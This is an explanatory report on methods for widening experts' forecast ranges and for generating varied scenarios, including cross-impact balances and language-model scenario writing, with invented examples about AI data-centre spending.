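| Task | People | Ordinary ranges | Ranges from bins |
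|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The temperature results depend on very few outcomes, because everyone in each experiment was forecasting nearly the same weather. The 29% figure comes from only 24 people. The questions about presidents are a better test because they have 16 different answers spread over the twentieth century, but they are trivia questions.

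The ranges from bins contained the truth more often because they were wider. In all three experiments, the middle of these ranges was no closer to the truth than the middle of the ordinary ranges. For the presidents, the ranges from bins were 36 years wide instead of 18. If errors follow a bell curve, doubling the width of the ordinary ranges would have raised their hit rate from 54% to about 86%, so the bins did no better than doubling would have.

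The bins' one advantage in Pittsburgh was a higher hit rate for ranges of about the same average width. When the same people gave the low and high ends in separate questions, the format that had helped in Soll and Klayman's study, their hit rate was only 74%. A few of them gave extreme answers, which raised the average width without adding many hits. Haran and colleagues think the bins did better because they limited how extreme anyone's range could be.

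The size of the bins also affects how wide the ranges are. In Washington, the forms covered 100 or 200 degrees in ten or twenty bins, plus an open-ended bin at each end. All four versions had a higher hit rate than the ordinary ranges. With ten-degree bins, the ranges were about 33 degrees wide on either form, so the span made no difference. But halving the size of the bins made the ranges narrower, because people with twenty bins put some probability in fewer than twice as many bins as people with ten (6.4 on average, compared with 4.2).

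People who had used bins for half of the presidents then gave wider ordinary ranges for the rest, 21 years on average instead of 16. Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* reports three more experiments on this carry-over, which occurred even when the later question was on a different subject. But it disappeared when the values people had seen beforehand were as varied as the bins, and when they had either very little or a lot of time to look at them. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, ran what they considered a cleaner test and didn't find the carry-over, so planners shouldn't count on it.

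### Wider ranges, more confident people

Hu and Simmons also tested whether filling in bins makes people less sure of their best guess. In ten experiments, people predicted sports results or other people's preferences, and everyone rated their confidence in the same way, whether or not they had used bins. Using bins usually raised confidence a little, though the researchers had expected the opposite. In two experiments on basketball scores, people who had filled in bins thought their guess was about five percentage points more likely to be close to the truth. Most people put more than half of their probability in the three bins nearest their guess, which seems to have made them more confident in it.

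The ranges calculated from their bins were still usually wider than the ones people gave directly. Some of that width may come from the form, if people feel they should put something in most bins. In the basketball experiments, one group first ticked the bins that might contain the answer, and more than 60% of them then gave some probability to bins they hadn't ticked.

This is a serious problem for researchers who want to know what people believe. It matters less to a planner, who mainly needs the range to contain the outcome. But width that comes from the form depends on how someone drew the bins rather than on how uncertain the answer is. A planner should also avoid asking experts how much they trust their best guess right after they fill in the form.

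### An AI question in bins

All the numbers in this example are invented. A planner wants to know how much the largest technology companies will spend on AI data centres in 2030. An expert's ordinary 90% range is $700 billion to $1,600 billion. She then fills in a form:

| Spending in 2030 (billions of dollars) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 250 | 1% |
| 250–350 | 3% |
| 350–500 | 6% |
| 500–700 | 14% |
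| 700–1,000 | 26% |
| 1,000–1,400 | 24% |
| 1,400–2,000 | 15% |
| 2,000–2,800 | 7% |
| Over 2,800 | 4% |

The planner starts with the 26% bin and adds 24%, 15%, 14% and 7%, which makes 86%. The next most probable neighbour is the 350–500 bin, with 6%. The planner needs only four more points to reach 90%, so takes the top two-thirds of that bin, down to 400. The 90% range is $400 billion to $2,800 billion. Its top is seven times its bottom, compared with 2.3 times for the range she gave directly.

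This rule gives roughly the narrowest range that contains 90% of her probability, so the probabilities below and above the range can differ. Here she gives a 6% chance that spending falls below the range and a 4% chance that it falls above. If the planner wants 5% on each side, the range becomes about $375 billion to $2,700 billion.

The bins grow by a factor of about 1.4 each time because spending compounds. Equal steps of $300 billion would put everything from a collapse to a modest fall in one or two bins and leave most of the form for very high spending. If she had put 15% in the open-ended top bin, the range would have had no upper end, and the planner would have had to ask her to divide that bin.

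Because bin size affects the ranges experts give, the planner could give half of the experts a form with finer bins. If that half gives much narrower ranges, part of the width of the other half's ranges comes from the form.

### Judging a range instead of producing one

Juslin and colleagues think people draw on a few remembered cases. If so, people should be better at judging someone else's range than at producing their own. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, tested this with 40 students. Half gave ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. The other half judged how likely each range was to contain the true figure.

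The judges' probabilities were only about ten percentage points too high on average, a much smaller error than that of the students who had produced the ranges. But when the judges gave ranges of their own, they were about as overconfident as the students. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two more experiments, in which judging ranges almost eliminated the overconfidence seen when people produced them.

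A planner needs a range and not just a probability, so Winman and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Choose a confidence level, such as 90%.
2. Show the expert a range around some starting value, which can be the expert's own guess, a colleague's guess or a random number.
3. Ask how likely the range is to contain the truth.
4. If the answer is above 90%, show a narrower range. If it is below 90%, show a wider one. Repeat until the answer is 90%.

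According to Haran and colleagues, the resulting ranges were less overprecise than those people gave directly, but people returned to narrow ranges as soon as the question changed. A planner would therefore have to use the procedure for every quantity.

The benefit of judging another person's range also depends on the two people remembering different cases. Hansson and colleagues point out that if both remembered exactly the same ones, judging a range would be no better than producing one. This could easily be a problem with AI forecasters, who share many of their sources. It may help to ask people from another field, such as energy or finance, to judge the AI experts' ranges. The test also used country populations, which the students had some chance of knowing, whereas nobody knows any cases from 2030.

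### Letting experts choose their confidence

Another approach is to let experts give a range they find natural and then say how sure they are of it. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked experts for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within their range.

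Three studies tested the questions on experts in their own fields. In two of them, 45 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. That is much better than in most earlier research, but the earlier studies used different people and different questions.

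Two of the studies give a fairer comparison because they test the four questions against a version in which the researchers set the confidence level. The four questions reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate improvement, but the uncertainty range extended from almost no benefit to a very large one.

Experts who choose their own confidence levels will choose different ones, so a planner has to convert their ranges to the same level. On a bell curve, the planner would multiply the width of a 60% range by about 1.5 to get an 80% range, and by nearly 2 to get a 90% range. Multipliers based on a bell curve can easily add too little width.

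People may be better at judging moderate confidence than high confidence. In a 2007 experiment, David Budescu and Ning Du showed 63 business students a year of monthly prices for real but unnamed stocks and asked them for ranges for the price in a later month. The students' 90% ranges contained the price 82% of the time, their 70% ranges were about right, and their 50% ranges were too wide. A planner could ask forecasters like these for 70% ranges and make them 1.6 times as wide to get 90% ranges.

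### Splitting the time to the horizon

People also give wider ranges for a distant date if they first give ranges for earlier ones. In *Unpacking the Future*, Jain, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) had some MBA students forecast three financial indicators three months ahead. Others forecast the same indicators one month ahead, then two, then three, and their ranges for the third month were wider on average. The researchers wanted to widen ranges because, according to *Unpacking the Future*, 90% ranges for future quantities usually contain the true value only 50–60% of the time.

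A likely explanation is that people underestimate how quickly uncertainty grows. If a price's monthly changes are independent and it could easily move 10% in one month, it could easily move about 17% in three months (10% × √3). Someone who has just given a one-month range will notice that the three-month range should be wider.

The researchers also found that the higher hit rates outweighed the loss of precision from wider ranges, so the forecasts improved overall. They saw the same effect with professionals and with different ways of asking, and asking about a single intermediate date was enough to produce a substantial benefit.

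For a 2030 question, the planner could ask for 2027 and 2028 first. This is less certain to help over four years than over three months. Related work that Haran describes split one-year forecasts into three and six months, which is still short compared with the horizon of most AI scenarios. Errors about AI may also grow faster than the square-root rule implies, because a forecaster who misjudges the rate of progress will be wrong in the same direction every year.

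### Unknowns, feedback and simple choices

Hu and Simmons list a 2017 study by Walters and colleagues among those in which asking people to think about what they don't know reduced overconfidence. That evidence is about confidence, though, and lower confidence doesn't always lead to ranges that contain the true value more often.

Similar prompts did little to lower confidence in Hu and Simmons's own experiments. Asking people to tick every bin that might contain the answer lowered their confidence slightly in one experiment and not at all in two others. Asking for several guesses tended to raise it. The researchers conclude that thinking about other outcomes helps only if people come to see them as more likely. Unlike the label on a bin, a list of unknowns could give people a reason to do so. For example, an expert who writes "I don't know how quickly power companies can connect new data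 centres" has a reason to take low spending seriously.

Feedback has better evidence behind it. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), overconfident forecasters improved significantly after seeing how they had done. They mostly learned to judge how much the series they were forecasting varied at random, so they widened their ranges where needed instead of making them enormous.

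The finance chiefs also saw the market's returns but widened their ranges too little, so feedback doesn't always work. Feedback is also hard to provide for a 2030 forecast. A planner could train experts on monthly AI questions instead, but short-term noise may be a poor guide to how far a four-year forecast can miss.

*More-Or-Less Elicitation* tests another method, in which people make a series of choices instead of giving numbers. A computer program then works out the range of values their choices haven't ruled out. For example, someone who is sure that the answer is closer to 60 than to 40 has ruled out everything below 50. In four experiments, including a forecasting task, the program greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that asked for values directly. Unlike the bins, it also produced more accurate best guesses.

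### Pooling several people's ranges

A planner with several experts can also combine their ranges afterwards, without changing the question. The result depends heavily on the rule. Suppose eight experts give these low and high ends for data-centre spending in 2030, in billions of dollars (again invented):

- Low ends: 300, 350, 400, 450, 500, 550, 650, 800
- High ends: 1,200, 1,400, 1,600, 1,900, 2,200, 2,800, 3,500, 6,000

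| Rule | Pooled range |
|---|---|
| Median low end to median high end | 475–2,050 |
| Average low end to average high end | 500–2,575 |
| Lower quartile of the low ends to upper quartile of the high ends | 375–3,150 |
| Lowest low end to highest high end | 300–6,000 |

Averaging the experts' low ends and their high ends gives a range exactly as wide as their ranges are on average. It can improve the hit rate only by shifting the range, so it doesn't do much about overprecision. Using the lowest low end and the highest high end can make the range too wide, because each new expert can widen it but never narrow it.

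Anil Gaba and colleagues compared ways of combining experts' ranges, using 90% ranges that 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave for five quantities up to three months ahead. In groups of 20, a range from the lowest low end to the highest high end contained the outcome almost every time, which is too often for a 90% range. Averaged ranges were still too narrow. Treating each analyst's range as a bell curve and averaging the curves reduced overconfidence substantially, because the combined curve includes the analysts' disagreement as well as each one's own doubt.

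The quartile rule is a simpler compromise. Researchers tried it on 90% ranges from 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students. Individual ranges contained the truth 33% of the time on general knowledge and 22% on economics and finance. The quartile rule raised the hit rate much more than averaging did, and groups of four were enough for most of the gain. In a second dataset of 80% ranges from 25 students, the quartile rule reached 81.5% with groups of eight, while averages and medians never exceeded 65%.

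The quartile rule did worse with Budescu and Du's business students, whose own 90% ranges already contained the stock price 82% of the time. With groups of four or more, the rule produced ranges that were too wide, containing the price more than 90% of the time. Taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends worked better.

There is less evidence that pooled ranges are better, and not just wider. On two of the questions the traders and students answered, the quartile and median rules did best on a score that penalises both width and misses, while the range from lowest to highest did rapidly worse as groups grew. Over all 20 questions, the quartile rule's scores usually improved with larger groups.

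None of these rules can correct an error that everyone makes. If spending reached $7 trillion in the invented example, even the widest pooled range would miss it. Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so pooling only those forecasters' ranges would probably have helped less than pooling did in these studies. Experts should at least give their ranges before they hear each other's.

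### Which methods have the best evidence

This ranking considers how well each method would probably work for AI forecasts, as well as how many experiments support it:

| Rank | Method | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pooling by quartiles or medians | Higher hit rates in three sets of data, including bank traders and stock forecasts | Can't remove errors that everyone shares |
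| 2 | Splitting the time to the horizon | Better forecasts even after allowing for width, including with professionals | Tested over months, not years |
| 3 | Judging a given range | Overconfidence fell sharply in three experiments | Judges may rely on the same cases as the people who drew the range |
| 4 | Bins | Higher hit rates in three experiments | Extra width depends partly on the form |
| 5 | Choices in a computer program | Less overconfidence and better guesses in four experiments | Needs special software |
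| 6 | Four questions | Tested on 79 experts in their own fields | Advantage over a standard question may be small |
| 7 | Feedback | Better ranges without excessive width | Needs outcomes soon after the forecasts |
| 8 | Listing unknowns | Lower confidence | Similar prompts often failed |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. Someone who cared only about the hit rate would rank bins higher, and someone who also needed an accurate best guess would rank the computer program higher.

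A planner can combine the first two methods with any of the others. For example, eight experts could fill in bins for 2028 and then for 2030, and the planner could pool the results. The gains may not add up, though. If the bins have already made each expert's range wide enough, the quartile rule will probably make the pooled range too wide, and using the median of each end is safer.

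## Generating scenarios that differ in kind

Better questions can widen an expert's range for data-centre spending, but they won't reveal that a scenario set omits public resistance to AI. To find the missing kinds of future, a team has to vary the drivers and look at how they combine. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how many combinations they cover, from four to several million.

### The two-axis grid

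According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, workshops often build their stories around the two drivers they consider most uncertain. The steps are simple:

1. List the drivers that could change the decision.
2. Choose the two that seem most important and most uncertain.
3. Take two opposite values of each, which gives four combinations.
4. Write a story for each combination.

Four scenarios can cover every combination of two yes-or-no drivers, but three drivers require eight, and the nine drivers that CFG used require 512.

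The choice of axes matters a great deal because every other driver is only a detail inside one of the four stories. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues recommend starting from the "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's current strategy takes for granted. Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, collected its executives' assumptions and chose two to challenge, one about whether AI would mainly replace jobs or create skilled ones and the other about how much the government would intervene in the labour market. Its final set contained the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

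The Finnish food company Fazer began by asking questions such as what it would do if sales volumes or profit margins fell sharply. These questions only widened the range of the company's own figures, and the team found they didn't stretch anyone's thinking. The team then asked what might change in the world around the company. In one resulting scenario, climate change badly damaged the crops Fazer depends on, and attempts to adapt failed. Until then, the team had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions.

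Starting from managers' assumptions keeps the scenarios relevant to them. But a driver that nobody at the company has thought about will probably not appear on the list of assumptions, so the method can still miss it.

### Working backwards

A team can also start from an outcome that its current set doesn't include and work out how the world might get there:

1. Describe the outcome in a sentence or two.
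2. Ask what would have to happen shortly before it.
3. Repeat the question until the chain reaches the present.
4. Drop the outcome if some step can't happen. Otherwise, write the story forwards and note the early steps as warning signs.

Suppose that in 2032 AI can do most office work, but fewer than one firm in ten uses it. Shortly before, insurers might have stopped covering mistakes made by AI because courts had made firms fully liable for them after a few very expensive failures. None of these steps is far-fetched, and they lead to very capable AI with limited use. The UK's first scenarios for 2030 included that combination only alongside an open-source disaster.

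Unum's workshop used a version of this method. Groups received cards with opposing claims about the future and mapped a sequence of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. The company was planning only to 2030, but the organisers chose the later date to encourage broader thinking.

The method can also widen a numerical range by giving people reasons to find its extremes plausible. In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer describes looking for reasons why American electricity demand in 2050 might be very high or very low. In her high case, hot summers and water shortages lead people to install air conditioning, desalinate seawater and switch to electric transport and heating, while efficiency improves no faster than before. Long-range plug-in hybrid cars alone add about 40% to a simple projection of past trends. In the low case, the climate stays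 mild and better efficiency cuts expected demand by about 40%.

Her range was much wider than those in the *Annual Energy Outlook* for 2008 and 2009, neither of which considered significant technological change by 2030. Some of the extra width is to be expected, because she was looking 20 years further ahead. The rest came from asking what could push demand to an extreme.

Working backwards takes a lot of effort for each scenario, and it reaches only the outcomes that someone thought to start from. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) combined working backwards with ordinary scenario building to explore how AI could change European innovation and work by 2045. The exercise involved twenty-one experts and produced two futures.

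### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis starts with all the combinations and removes those that contradict themselves. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) used it to describe human civilisation 1,000 years from now, as a guide for astronomers searching for signs of technology on other planets. An influential idea in that field is that a civilisation's energy use grows for thousands of years, until the civilisation has to expand into space.

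The method has three steps:

1. State the question precisely and break it into a few drivers.
2. Make a table of every value each driver can take. Haqq-Misra and colleagues had two kinds of economy (scarce or plentiful resources), four kinds of politics (rule by one, by few, by all or by none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed). That gives 16 combinations, and they made a second table for technology.
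3. Strike out the combinations that can't exist.

Merging similar futures left ten scenarios. Three have no growth, two have collapsed to a stable state, one alternates between growth and collapse, and four continue to grow. Only one grows fast enough that it could lead to interstellar expansion. Nobody can check these scenarios against events, but they include more kinds of future than steady growth alone.

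The third step is manageable because the team can judge values in pairs. Fifteen drivers with three values each have more than 14 million combinations, but only 945 pairs of values from different drivers. If the team decides that two values can't occur together, it removes every combination containing both.

A team can also lose important futures at this step. With yes-or-no drivers, striking out one pair of values removes a quarter of the combinations. Haqq-Misra and colleagues first describe the step as removing logically impossible or paradoxical scenarios, but in their fuller description it also removes unlikely ones. CFG's team struck out state rivalry without automated AI research because it seemed implausible. It is safer to delete only impossible combinations and list the unlikely ones separately for review before the team chooses its final scenarios.

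### Scoring how drivers push each other

Morphological analysis treats two values as either compatible or not. Cross-impact balances, a method from 2001, allows for weaker influences. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains how it works. Experts score how much each value of one driver promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A combination is consistent if no driver has another value that the rest of the combination favours more strongly.

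This invented example has three drivers: how capable AI is, how strongly the public resists it, and how many firms use it. Each number is a push towards the value at the top of its column. The push towards the opposite value is the same number with the sign reversed, so −3 for wide use means +3 for limited use.

| If the scenario has | Very capable AI | Strong resistance | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
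| Very capable AI | | +2 | +2 |
| Less capable AI | | −1 | −2 |
| Strong resistance | 0 | | −3 |
| Weak resistance | 0 | | +1 |
| Wide use | +1 | 0 | |
| Limited use | 0 | 0 | |

These scores assume that capable AI attracts customers but also alarms the public, that strong resistance leads to laws and boycotts that keep firms away, and that wide use brings in money for developing better AI.

Many people would probably start with a future in which AI is very capable, resistance is weak and most firms use it. To check this combination, we add up the pushes on each driver:

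- Capability gets +1 from wide use and 0 from weak resistance, so very capable AI fits.
- Use gets +2 from very capable AI and +1 from weak resistance, so wide use fits.
- Resistance gets +2 from very capable AI and 0 from wide use, so it should be strong. Weak resistance doesn't fit.

The combination is therefore inconsistent. The next step is to change whatever doesn't fit and add up the pushes again. With strong resistance, use gets +2 and −3, a total of −1, so it changes to limited. Everything now fits, including capability, because its total of 0 is a tie and the rule allows ties. The two changes suggest a story in which AI spreads quickly, the public turns against it and firms stop using it.

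Of the eight possible combinations, only two are consistent. The other one has less capable AI, weak resistance and limited use.

The result depends heavily on a single score. If the push of strong resistance on wide use is −2 instead of −3, very capable AI and strong resistance are consistent with both wide and limited use. If it is −1, they are consistent only with wide use. A team that relied on one table could miss a future because of a small difference in judgement. It should try several plausible versions of the scores and keep every combination that is consistent in any of them.

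Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, do this by attaching a confidence level to each score and drawing many random versions of the table. A score's standard deviation is 1.5 at the lowest confidence level and 0.2 at the highest. Suppose the team in the example had the lowest confidence in its −3, and errors follow a bell curve. If only that score varied, it would be above −2 in about a quarter of the versions, and in those, limited use would drop out of the futures with very capable AI.

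Inconsistent combinations can also exist for a while. In the example, weak resistance and wide use don't last together because capable AI eventually alarms the public, but the basic method doesn't account for how long this takes. If it takes ten years, a scenario set for 2030 should include that combination.

The method can rule out far more combinations than checking pairs does. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence each other's opinions, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In both, two people who don't directly influence each other hold the same opinion, a pattern that judging each pair separately could easily miss.

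Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes software called ScenarioWizard that tests every combination. Most of the work is therefore agreeing on the scores. Fifteen drivers with three values each need 1,890 scores, since each pair of drivers needs nine scores in each direction.

### A test on the climate scenarios of 2000

*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applied cross-impact balances to the IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios. It scored how the scenarios' drivers affect each other, ranked a very large number of combinations by consistency and checked where the published storylines fell. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The set also had too few futures in which the world's economy relied heavily on carbon.

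Schweizer reports that, in the thesis research behind the study, some of these carbon-heavy futures were perfectly consistent and stayed consistent when she changed the scores. Their emissions could have been higher than any in the published set. The lowest-emission scenarios became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had more influence. The IPCC's instructions had ruled out new climate policies, so she recommended making policy an explicit driver.

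She notes that the research anticipated the later observation that emissions were growing as fast as in the highest IPCC scenarios. In 2010, this looked like good support for the method. But growth later slowed, and total emissions stayed within the range of the 2000 set. The carbon-heavy futures were still worth including in 2000, when nobody knew how cheap renewable energy would become. But a high consistency score shows only that the parts of a future support each other, according to the experts who supplied the scores, and not that the future is likely.

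Kemp-Benedict (2012) responded favourably to the study in *Telling better stories*, concluding that cross-impact balances should be useful for building the next climate scenarios.

### Whether the exercise changes people's minds

A varied set of scenarios is little use if its readers still expect the same future as before. Scenario planning is supposed to counter tunnel vision and anchoring, but the evidence that it does so is mixed, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, who cite a 2023 review of earlier reviews.

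Showing managers a new kind of future probably makes them give it more weight, since people in the fault-tree experiment largely overlooked causes they couldn't see. But people in Hu and Simmons's experiments who spread their probability over many outcomes usually became slightly more confident in their best guess. Managers who consider an extreme scenario and find it ridiculous may likewise become surer of what they already expected.

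A detailed story can also make readers too confident in the scenario. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a story depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

Ramirez and colleagues report that Fazer's managers began to question parts of their strategy that they had taken for granted. This is encouraging, but two of the four authors work at the companies they describe, and the article doesn't compare managers' forecasts before and after. A team could easily do so by asking participants for a few forecast ranges and a list of the futures they consider possible, once before the exercise and again a month after it. If the ranges have narrowed but the lists haven't grown, the exercise has probably made people more confident without broadening their view.

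### A program that lists reachable futures

Grids, morphological tables and cross-impact balances produce end states, and someone must then explain how the world reaches them. Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, works with sequences of events instead. An analyst describes the starting situation, the events that can happen, the conditions each event needs and what each actor wants. The program then finds every outcome that a believable chain of events can reach within a fixed number of steps, and returns one story for each. To count as believable, an action must serve the actor's aims, respond to someone else's action or prepare for a later action that does either.

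The larger of the two case studies covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, with 65 types of event, from public statements to attacks. These countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible combinations. Starting from 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found eight combinations that included a war.

Five of the 15 pairs are at war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of those pairs had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had fought. Five pairs picked at random would have had a 2% chance of including all three that fought.

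But random picking is too weak a baseline, because the starting data already described seven of the 15 pairs as tense or hostile, including all three that later fought. Picking five pairs at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. The program did better than that, but much of its success came from being given data on which countries were already on bad terms.

The set also missed an important combination, all three wars at once, which happened for a few days in June 2025. None of the eight scenarios has the war in Ukraine alongside another war. Allowing seven events adds a scenario with both the Russia-Ukraine war and a war between Iran and the United States, but none with all three. The set was too narrow in kind by the definition used for scenario sets, even though it included each war separately.

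Some of the stories are also odd. In the program's version of events, Ukraine asks Iran for help and then threatens Russia before Russia attacks. Yet the starting data listed Iran as hostile to Ukraine.

The other case study is about how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. For the Suez Canal, its three drivers are whether the canal is closed, whether ships are taking another route and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. The set included two Suez disruptions, but the researchers don't count the March 2021 blockage as a success because they had used it to decide how far traffic must fall before the program treats a route as closed.

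The later diversion of ships from the Red Sea does count, but the program's story gave it the wrong cause. In the story, ships change route because something blocks the canal, and the authorities later clear it, whereas the real ships were avoiding attacks. A company that prepared for the program's version might have expected the disruption to end within weeks, but ships were still taking the longer route two years later.

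In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because the diversion had delayed their supplies. No scenario in the Suez set included such stoppages. In the program, a manufacturer stops a line only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which is more than five events. Even with seven events allowed, the program found no new outcomes for Suez. Part of the problem is that it counts every late delivery as one event, however long the delay, while a single long delay can stop a real factory.

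### How much hindsight could help

The researchers checked the program's results in 2026, when they could look up what had happened since January 2021. They chose the six countries, the events and the conditions for each event, and they set the limit at five events because that is the smallest limit that allows two wars in one scenario. Simply choosing countries that later fought lets the set include their wars.

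A looser definition of war for judging outcomes also helped. The program's starting data treats a pair as at war only if each side used force against the other at least 280 times in a week of news reports. To judge what happened later, the researchers counted as war any case in which each side struck the other's forces or territory, which included the fighting between Iran and the United States from 22 to 24 June 2025.

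As precautions, the researchers used only data from before 2021 for the starting situation, took the types of conflict event from an existing catalogue, and drew the supply-chain events from research published before 2021. The program's omission of the production stops is also reassuring, since anyone adjusting it to fit the past would probably have included them. But these precautions can't show how the program would do on a question whose answer nobody knows yet. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test. They could test the program properly by publishing its scenarios for the next five years and leaving them unchanged.

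Using the program for AI would be harder than using it for wars. Political scientists have a catalogue of what countries do to each other, but there is no similar catalogue of what can happen in AI development. Any event the analyst leaves out can't appear in a scenario. When drought limited traffic through the Panama Canal, for example, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. The program couldn't include this because its model had no railway.

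### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can write a hundred scenarios in the time a workshop needs for one, but they may all describe much the same future. Fazer and Unum used language models to research their assumptions and to turn workshop notes into finished stories. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time needed for stories by 50% and for videos by 40%. However, people had already chosen which futures to describe, so the two cases don't show that models add variety.

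*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared short scenarios written by three OpenAI models with scenarios written by people. GPT-4 used the smallest variety of words of the three. A version of GPT-3 trained on human scenarios wrote with much more variety. Experts couldn't tell the models' scenarios from the human ones.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. Counting different words is also a poor measure of variety in kind, because two stories can describe the same future in different words. Still, the experts' failure to tell the scenarios apart is a warning that a planner who finds each scenario convincing may not notice that twenty of them share the same drivers.

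Asking one model to play several experts is a possible remedy. Ross and Ross had Google's Gemini 3 Flash play a panel of five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The panel chose 15 drivers for Germany's energy transition and filled in a cross-impact table. Ross and Ross instructed the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. With the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, anyone can look up the reasoning behind a score, which is rarely possible after a human workshop. Rerunning the panel costs little, so a team can easily see how much the scores vary.

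But the five experts all come from one model with one set of training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right, as was agreement among the British energy scenarios of the 2000s. The panel also has to settle on one answer for each item, which can hide a disagreement that would have kept another future in the set. Ross and Ross mention using a different model for each expert. This would probably help somewhat, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Dong and Yakura (2026) argue in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* that language models can't reproduce or sustain the creativity that comes from differences between people.

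A team can also ask many different people for scenarios. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) collected short stories from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union about how generative AI might affect the news in five years. The three groups expected different effects, so a workshop of developers alone would have missed some of them. But the instructions limited the stories to risks and negative effects, so the set leaves out favourable futures, as the UK government's first set did.

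For now, it seems best to get variety from a table of drivers and use the language model for the writing. The team picks combinations of driver values from a morphological or cross-impact table and asks the model to write a story for each. Someone who hasn't seen the table then reads each story and records each driver's value. If two stories have the same values, the model has probably reverted to a familiar future. This check also catches contradictions within a story, which Abdelwahed and colleagues describe as a common fault in fiction by language models.

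## Choosing a few scenarios from thousands

A computer can turn a table of drivers into thousands of scenarios, a collection researchers call an ensemble. An ensemble can miss the same futures as a handful of scenarios if everything in it rests on the same assumptions. It also contains far more scenarios than anyone will read, so a team still has to choose the few that people will use.

### Making an ensemble

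The usual way to make an ensemble is to run one model with many inputs. In *Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges*, Wessel, Iyer and colleagues chose a few values for each of eleven factors, such as population growth and countries' climate pledges. They then ran a single global model on 5,760 combinations of these values.

With more inputs, there are too many combinations to run, so analysts draw the values at random. In *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems*, Frey, Cao and colleagues studied Germany's power supply in 2030. For each run, they drew values for 80 inputs, such as the price of carbon emissions, from ranges in earlier studies, and a program found the cheapest power system for those values. They also varied five modelling choices, which brought the total to more than 11,000 runs.

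Some of these choices changed the results a lot. Most studies use a single year of weather. When Frey and colleagues used 24 years instead of only 2018, which was unusually sunny, all seven results they tracked changed significantly, including cost, emissions and land use. When they drew the inputs from bell curves instead of giving every value in a range the same chance, the average cost fell by about 25%, mainly because average electricity demand fell from 716 to 636 terawatt-hours. An ensemble's average is a poor forecast because it can shift this much when nothing about Germany has changed.

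The paper also checks how many runs a study needs. For most results, the average of 100 runs was within 5% of the average of 3,000. Land use took about 400 runs to get that close, and the largest power shortage took about 1,000 because a few runs had very severe shortages.

An ensemble can have a steady average and still miss possible outcomes. Rolling a die 11,000 times gives a very accurate average but never produces a seven. The German ranges came from earlier studies, so if those studies all underestimated a technology, the 11,000 runs did too.

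### The cheapest path and the real one

Every German run also assumed that the country would build the cheapest system. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) tested this assumption with a hindcast of the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014. The model used historical demand, fuel prices and construction costs, so wrong guesses about these could explain little of the difference between the cheapest path and the real one.

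The real path cost 9–23% more than the cheapest, depending on the assumptions. Britain built gas power stations very quickly in the 1990s, while the cheapest path had less gas and more coal and nuclear power. The two paths differ partly because the model used gas prices from after 2000, which investors in 1990 couldn't know. The government also wanted new companies to compete with the established coal generators, and accepted that their gas plants might cost more than the plants they replaced.

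Trutnevyte's remedy is to look for very different paths that cost nearly as little:

1. Find the cheapest path.
2. Set a limit on cost, such as 20% above the cheapest.
3. Have the computer generate many paths that meet demand and stay within the limit, whether or not they are cheap.
4. Keep the few that differ most from each other.

With a limit of 23%, the model produced 500 paths. The capacity of individual sources, such as coal, gas and nuclear power, varied between paths by 10 to 40 gigawatts. The nine most different paths included one dominated by coal, one with another rush to gas, and several with wind power.

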